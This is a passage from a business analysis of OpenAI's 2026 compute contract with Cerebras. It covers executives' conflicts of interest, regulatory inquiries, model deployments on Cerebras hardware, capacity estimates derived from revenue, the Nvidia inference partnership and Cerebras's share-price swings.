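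OpenAI therefore had a procedure that should have covered Cerebras. No public record appears to show whether the committee reviewed the deal, what Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo told it, or whether any of them stepped aside. OpenAI did not respond when Business Insider asked about Altman's stake, and Cerebras declined to comment.

Altman answered only in general terms at the trial, saying that he had disclosed all his conflicts and had stepped aside from deals "as appropriate," The Mendocino Voice reported. That answer doesn't establish whether he recused himself from the Cerebras deal. In at least one other case, he took part despite a large personal stake. When Molo asked him about a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit, Altman said the board had asked him to join the talks because he knew the most about the matter, according to GeekWire.

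Altman had a large stake in Helion, another OpenAI partner. He left its board in March 2026 because the two companies were looking to work together, Khaleej Times reported. He had no board seat at Cerebras, so he could have dealt with that conflict only by selling his shares or staying out of the decision.

Brockman would also have been a poor choice to judge the deal in Altman's place. He owned Cerebras shares, and in 2017 Altman had given him part of the office that manages Altman's personal investments, then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk at the time that Brockman might have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result.

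Several officials and campaigners asked for more information in May 2026:

- **May 8:** The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether nonprofits' money was artificially inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. Its chairman, James Comer, requested the audit committee's documents and a briefing from the official who oversees conflicts, according to Hoodline's *Comer Demands Answers From Sam Altman Over OpenAI Deals* (2026).
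- **May 12:** Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when it goes public. They argued that state pension funds would in effect have to buy its shares and so would be exposed to any problems with Altman's investments, according to Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).
- **May 26:** EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the Cerebras contract itself. It called the leaders' shares "evidence of self-dealing."

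The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers deals in which a director of a nonprofit has a material financial interest. Such a deal can be valid if the other directors knew about the interest, approved the deal beforehand, and had good reason to think that the deal was fair and that the nonprofit could not have got better terms elsewhere. Most of OpenAI's directors had no known stake in Cerebras, so they could have approved the contract without Altman and D'Angelo.

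The section may not apply. Brockman was no longer a director in 2025, and a court might not consider Altman's $3.2 million stake material, given his wealth. In addition, the law governs nonprofits, but the customer was presumably OpenAI's for-profit business, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees. In late May it was unclear whether Bonta would open an investigation, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026).

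## Has OpenAI used Cerebras's systems as planned?

OpenAI has used the systems for the kind of work it announced, but on a small scale so far. It put a coding model on them four weeks after the January announcement and one of its main models in August. Cerebras does not appear to have published how many megawatts it has delivered to OpenAI. Based on its revenue, the average was probably 33 to 57 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, far short of the 250 megawatts that an even delivery schedule would reach by the end of the year. In late September, OpenAI chose Nvidia GPUs for a service much like the one it had launched on Cerebras in August. Cerebras's shares now trade well below their listing price.

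### The first product

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its first model to run on Cerebras chips. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026), it was a less powerful but faster version of OpenAI's latest Codex software. Programmers could use it for quick jobs such as editing one piece of code or running tests, and could interrupt it mid-task. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the model's speed at more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI offered it as a research preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

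Codex-Spark matched the emphasis OpenAI's leaders had put on speed for coding when they spoke to reporters in January. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 3,000-token answer takes three seconds. Less powerful models are also usually smaller, which suits Cerebras because each wafer has little memory.

The release came 50 days after the companies signed their contract. Cerebras could hardly have built and filled a new data center in that time, so Codex-Spark most likely ran on machines it already had. The release is therefore only weak evidence that the promised capacity was arriving, though it is good evidence that the two companies' software worked together. OpenAI had said in January that it would add the capacity in phases, "expanding across workloads," and it started modestly, with a preview for one group of subscribers.

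### The listing and OpenAI's shares

Cerebras went public on May 14, selling 30 million shares at $185 each. That would have raised $5.55 billion, but Cerebras (2026) later reported proceeds of $6.4 billion, so the banks that ran the sale evidently bought about 4.5 million more shares, as such banks often can. The share price more than doubled on the first day, peaking at $386.34. By the end of June, Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than eight times what OpenAI had lent it.

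In July, OpenAI used its warrant to buy 10,033,508 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $100 in total. This is exactly the number of shares in the first two parts of the warrant combined, so OpenAI had met the conditions for both. The conditions for the second part depended partly on Cerebras's market value, and the high share price after the listing probably satisfied them.

The purchase included no shares from the third and largest part of the warrant, which depends on delivery dates for computing capacity. OpenAI had no obvious reason to leave vested shares unbought at that price, so probably none of those shares had vested by July.

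OpenAI's 10 million shares would have been worth $1.86 billion at the listing price. At the closing price on December 4, they were worth $1.06 billion, slightly more than the loan. It is not known whether OpenAI still holds them all.

### One of OpenAI's main models on Cerebras

On August 13, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster tier of its service for software developers. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras systems at up to 750 tokens per second. This was a bigger technical achievement than Codex-Spark, because Sol was not a cut-down model. In May, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud was still gpt-oss-120b, and observers had doubted that the company's wafers could handle the biggest models. Feldman told analysts on August 12 that GPT-5.6 Sol "lays to rest any of the remaining concerns," according to a transcript from the stock-tracking service Stock Alarm.

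He was right that Cerebras can run such a model quickly. But in her post for Cerebras, Er doesn't say how many wafers the model needs or how many users they can serve at once, so the preview doesn't settle the question of cost.

Cerebras ran two tests of the service itself:

- **Humanity's Last Exam**, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, with comparable accuracy.
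- **GDP-Val**, a set of tasks from professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as in its standard version, with no loss of quality.

GDP-Val is the better test of the hardware because it compares a model with itself. The exam compares two different models, each running in its maker's coding software, and one may write longer answers than the other.

The GDP-Val result also shows how much of an agent's time a faster chip can save. Feldman said Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as fast, presumably compared with the standard service. If so, for a task that went from 100 minutes to about 18, the model must have spent about 91 of the original minutes generating tokens, which Cerebras cut to nine. The other nine minutes, for things like reading prompts and running other software, didn't change and are now half the total. Making the chip even faster would therefore help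 less and less unless the companies also speed up the rest.

Only selected customers could use Ultrafast. Er wrote that access would "expand as capacity grows," so a capacity shortage was apparently one reason for the limit. The service had been running for some time by then, since Cerebras dates its Humanity's Last Exam run to July 10.

### How much capacity has Cerebras delivered?

In its August results, Cerebras reported more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity that was live or due by the end of 2027. That figure covers all its customers, not just OpenAI, and includes buildings that were not finished.

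The best available estimate comes from revenue. OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter, Prior reports. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Cerebras had forecast revenue of about $215 million for the quarter, leaving out data center reimbursements and the accounting cost of customer warrants.
2. It probably did better. In December, analysts expected about $950 million for the year, $65 million above the middle of the company's August forecast. If the whole difference came from the third quarter, revenue was about $280 million.
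3. OpenAI's 34% would then be between $73 million and $95 million.
4. The contract works out at $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, depending on how long OpenAI keeps each installment.
5. At those prices, OpenAI was paying for an average of 33 to 57 megawatts during the quarter.

This is 13 to 23% of 250 megawatts. The estimate is rough, because the first installments may be priced differently and machines that started running in September would add little to the quarter's revenue. But it would have to be far too low for Cerebras to have delivered close to 250 megawatts by the end of September.

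It also doesn't look likely to reach 250 megawatts by the end of December. OpenAI would be paying for an average of about 115 megawatts at most, even assuming that third-quarter revenue was only $215 million, analysts are right about the full year, and all the growth in the fourth quarter comes from OpenAI. Chief Financial Officer Bob Komin gave another hint on the August call, when he said Cerebras had already contracted for "3x or 4x more" facilities for its growth in 2027. If he was comparing the 600 megawatts with Cerebras's capacity at the end of 2026, that capacity would be 150 to 200 megawatts for all its customers together.

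Cerebras does not seem to be short of chips. Komin said the company was on course to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026 and had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC. Feldman called data center space "the bottleneck for the entire industry." Cerebras had found sites in 13 places, including Alabama, Finland and Saskatchewan, but it can't earn anything from its machines until the buildings are ready.

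In the meantime, Cerebras rented back systems it had sold. It told investors in June that this would let it serve its contracted customers sooner. It did not say whom it was renting from, but G42 and MBZUAI, its Abu Dhabi customers, had bought most of its hardware, so one of them is the most likely source. Cerebras's adjusted gross margin fell from 46.5% in the first quarter to 40.6% in the second, and Komin blamed the rentals for about five percentage points of the drop.

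OpenAI's use was growing nonetheless. Komin listed its increased deployment first among the reasons cloud revenue rose from $33 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $126 million a year later. Reimbursements for data center costs, which OpenAI pays under its contract, grew from $4.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.5 million in the second.

The slow start was probably part of the plan. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to record about $3.7 billion of its contracted revenue by the end of 2027. In August 2026, it forecast revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026 and more than three times as much for 2027, or at least $3.5 billion over the two years. The forecast includes some sales that were not under contract in 2025, so the two totals aren't exactly comparable, but they show no sign of a large delay. The value of Cerebras's outstanding contracts had also risen slightly,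 from $24.6 billion to $25.4 billion at the end of June, so OpenAI can't have canceled much, if anything, by then.

The real test will come in 2027, when an even schedule would require 500 megawatts for OpenAI by the end of the year, leaving only about 100 of the 600 for everyone else.

With OpenAI providing 34% of its revenue, Cerebras looks less dependent on a single customer than in 2025, when MBZUAI provided 62%. Feldman told analysts that OpenAI would "shrink as a percentage of our revenue over time," though he expected it to remain a meaningful part in 2027. OpenAI's share will probably rise first, because its order makes up more than $20 billion of the $25.4 billion under contract, and Cerebras has recorded very little of that order as revenue so far.

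### Why did OpenAI run GPT-6.1 Sol on Nvidia GPUs?

In late September, CNBC reported that OpenAI was using Nvidia GPUs for the Ultrafast mode of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Cerebras's shares fell 20% over the week, to their lowest level since the listing, according to 杨. That Friday, Altman wrote on X that Cerebras was a close partner and that the two companies were still working together at the frontier of speed. The following Monday, the shares rose more than 10% at one point.

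Investors feared, with some reason, that OpenAI was gradually moving its most important inference to Nvidia. Ultrafast was the name of the service OpenAI had launched on Cerebras only six or seven weeks earlier, and Cerebras's selling point was speed. Feldman had told analysts in August that fast answers from a leading model were available only through his company's partnership with OpenAI. If GPUs could now run a newer model fast enough for OpenAI to sell it under the same name, his claim was no longer true.

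Analysts at Citi disagreed and left their revenue forecasts for Cerebras through 2028 unchanged. They thought AI developers would normally launch a new model on hardware they run themselves and later move it to outside systems such as Cerebras's cloud, so it was too early to conclude much from one launch. They were more worried about Cerebras's gross margin, which they said could hurt investors' confidence if it kept falling.

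Citi's explanation makes practical sense. Cerebras has to translate each model with its own compiler and divide it among wafers, while OpenAI already runs most of its inference on GPUs. Codex-Spark followed the same pattern, as a faster version of software OpenAI already had. But in August Cerebras had described itself as a "launch partner" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests it may not have expected to wait for the next model.

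A simpler possibility is that Cerebras had no room for another large model, if it was supplying 33 to 57 megawatts and a lack of capacity still limited GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers. OpenAI could then have had to choose GPUs even if it wanted to use Cerebras. No public statement confirms this, but it fits what both companies said about capacity in August.

OpenAI may still have been planning new uses for Cerebras's systems. On September 25, Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that published 杨's article, reported that OpenAI was considering a $500 "Pro Max" plan with the fastest version of Codex, which might run on Cerebras systems.

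Altman's post is weaker evidence because he did not commit to putting any particular model on Cerebras, and both he and OpenAI had a financial interest in the share price. If OpenAI still held all its shares, each $1 increase in the price added $10 million to their value.

OpenAI is unlikely to leave suddenly, because its contract is take-or-pay and it would pay twice for any work it moved from Cerebras to GPUs. Citi could therefore keep its forecasts through 2028 even if the pessimists were right about OpenAI's preferences. The danger for Cerebras is that OpenAI will decline to extend the contract or to use its option on another 1.25 gigawatts.

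If Citi is right, GPT-6.1 Sol or a successor should be running on Cerebras within months. The investors who sold would have a stronger case if OpenAI kept a series of new models on GPUs and ran only older ones on Cerebras.

### Splitting the work with Nvidia

On December 1, Cerebras and NVIDIA announced a multiyear collaboration that gives each company's machines a different part of inference. They call this disaggregated inference, and it works like this:

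1. A rack of Nvidia GPUs processes the user's prompt and builds the key-value cache, the stored notes that the model needs in order to write its answer.
2. The GPUs send the cache over a network to Cerebras systems.
3. The Cerebras systems generate the answer, one token at a time.
4. Dynamo, Nvidia's inference software, coordinates the two stages.

The division suits both designs. A GPU can apply each set of parameters it fetches to thousands of prompt tokens at once, so its slower memory matters much less than how much arithmetic it can do. The wafer's fast memory and short connections help with the answer, because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

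Sending the cache between machines uses up little of the time saved, even though the connection into a wafer is slow, because the system sends the cache once per prompt rather than once per token. For gpt-oss-120b, the largest possible cache is about 4.8 gigabytes. At 150 gigabytes per second, one wafer could receive it in about 0.03 seconds, and several wafers could each receive a part at the same time.

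Agents stand to gain the most, because their prompts grow as they work. An agent that reads files, runs a program and checks the result has to process the new text before writing its next step. In the GDP-Val example, half of the remaining time went to things other than generating tokens, probably including prompt processing.

Cerebras benefits mainly because its machines spend more of their time on the work they do best, which raises their total output, where they are weaker than GPUs. Cerebras had already agreed to build similar combinations with AMD and with AWS, whose Trainium chips would process the prompts. It claimed that adding AMD's GPUs would increase its total output up to fivefold at the same speed, but this company forecast may not apply to Nvidia's equipment.

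It is less clear who would profit from the extra output under the OpenAI contract. Quinn Bolton, an analyst at Needham & Co., asked Feldman in August whether serving OpenAI with the AMD combination would bring Cerebras more revenue. Feldman replied that more output per system generally means more revenue but declined to discuss the contract. OpenAI's order is in megawatts, so if the price per megawatt is fixed, much of the benefit would go to OpenAI, which would get more tokens for the same money. But the GPUs would also need some of the power, leaving less for the Cerebras machines.

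The collaboration was surprising because Nvidia and Cerebras had competed to provide OpenAI's fast inference. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather have at least half of an agent's workload on its own hardware than lose all of it to a rival. The partnership makes it easier for Cerebras to sell to companies that already own many Nvidia GPUs.

OpenAI fits that description, since it depends on Nvidia for most of its inference. With a combined system, it could process a new model's prompts on GPUs and generate the answers on Cerebras, instead of choosing one supplier for the whole service as it did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

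The first version pairs Nvidia's GB300 racks with Cerebras's CS-3 systems. The companies planned to offer it in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026 and had begun installing it in customers' data centers. They planned versions for 2027 with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5.

### Worries about OpenAI's spending

The good news from Nvidia lifted Cerebras's shares for only a few days. On December 3, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its revenue target for the fourth quarter. Cerebras lost almost 18% of its value the next day, and Oracle, which has far larger contracts with OpenAI, fell more than 9%.

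Cerebras's shares had been volatile since the listing. They fell in August after the second-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*), even though the company had beaten its own forecasts. They partly recovered in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

| Date in 2026 | News | Cerebras's shares |
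|---|---|---|
| May 14 | First day of trading | From $185 to a peak of $386.34 |
| Mid-August | Second-quarter results | Down nearly 20% |
| Late September to early October | GPT-6.1 Sol's Ultrafast mode runs on Nvidia GPUs | Down 20% in a week |
| The following Monday | Altman has called Cerebras a close partner | Up more than 10% at one point |
| November 12 | Higher revenue and a deal with Microsoft | Up 17% |
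| December 4 | OpenAI is behind its revenue target | Down almost 18%, to $105.36 |

Half of these moves followed news about OpenAI rather than about Cerebras's results. At $105.36, the shares were 43% below the listing price but 18% above what private investors had paid in January.

OpenAI can easily afford its current bill from Cerebras. It probably paid Cerebras less than $100 million for the third quarter, and its revenue at the end of November was running at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Even the whole contract averages about $2.9 billion a year, only 6% of revenue at that rate.

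OpenAI has promised much more to other suppliers than to Cerebras, on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing quickly. But according to Prior, its revenue has been roughly flat since September. Earlier in the year, S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's contracted business, which has since reached $664 billion. If OpenAI can't pay bills of that size, its smaller payments to Cerebras would also be at risk.

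A milder shortage of money would be more likely to affect the optional part of the Cerebras deal. The extra 1.25 gigawatts would cost OpenAI about $33 billion, and it can decline them without penalty. It would lose only the warrant shares attached to that capacity, about 14.6 million if the shares vest in proportion to capacity. Those shares were worth $1.5 billion at the December 4 price.
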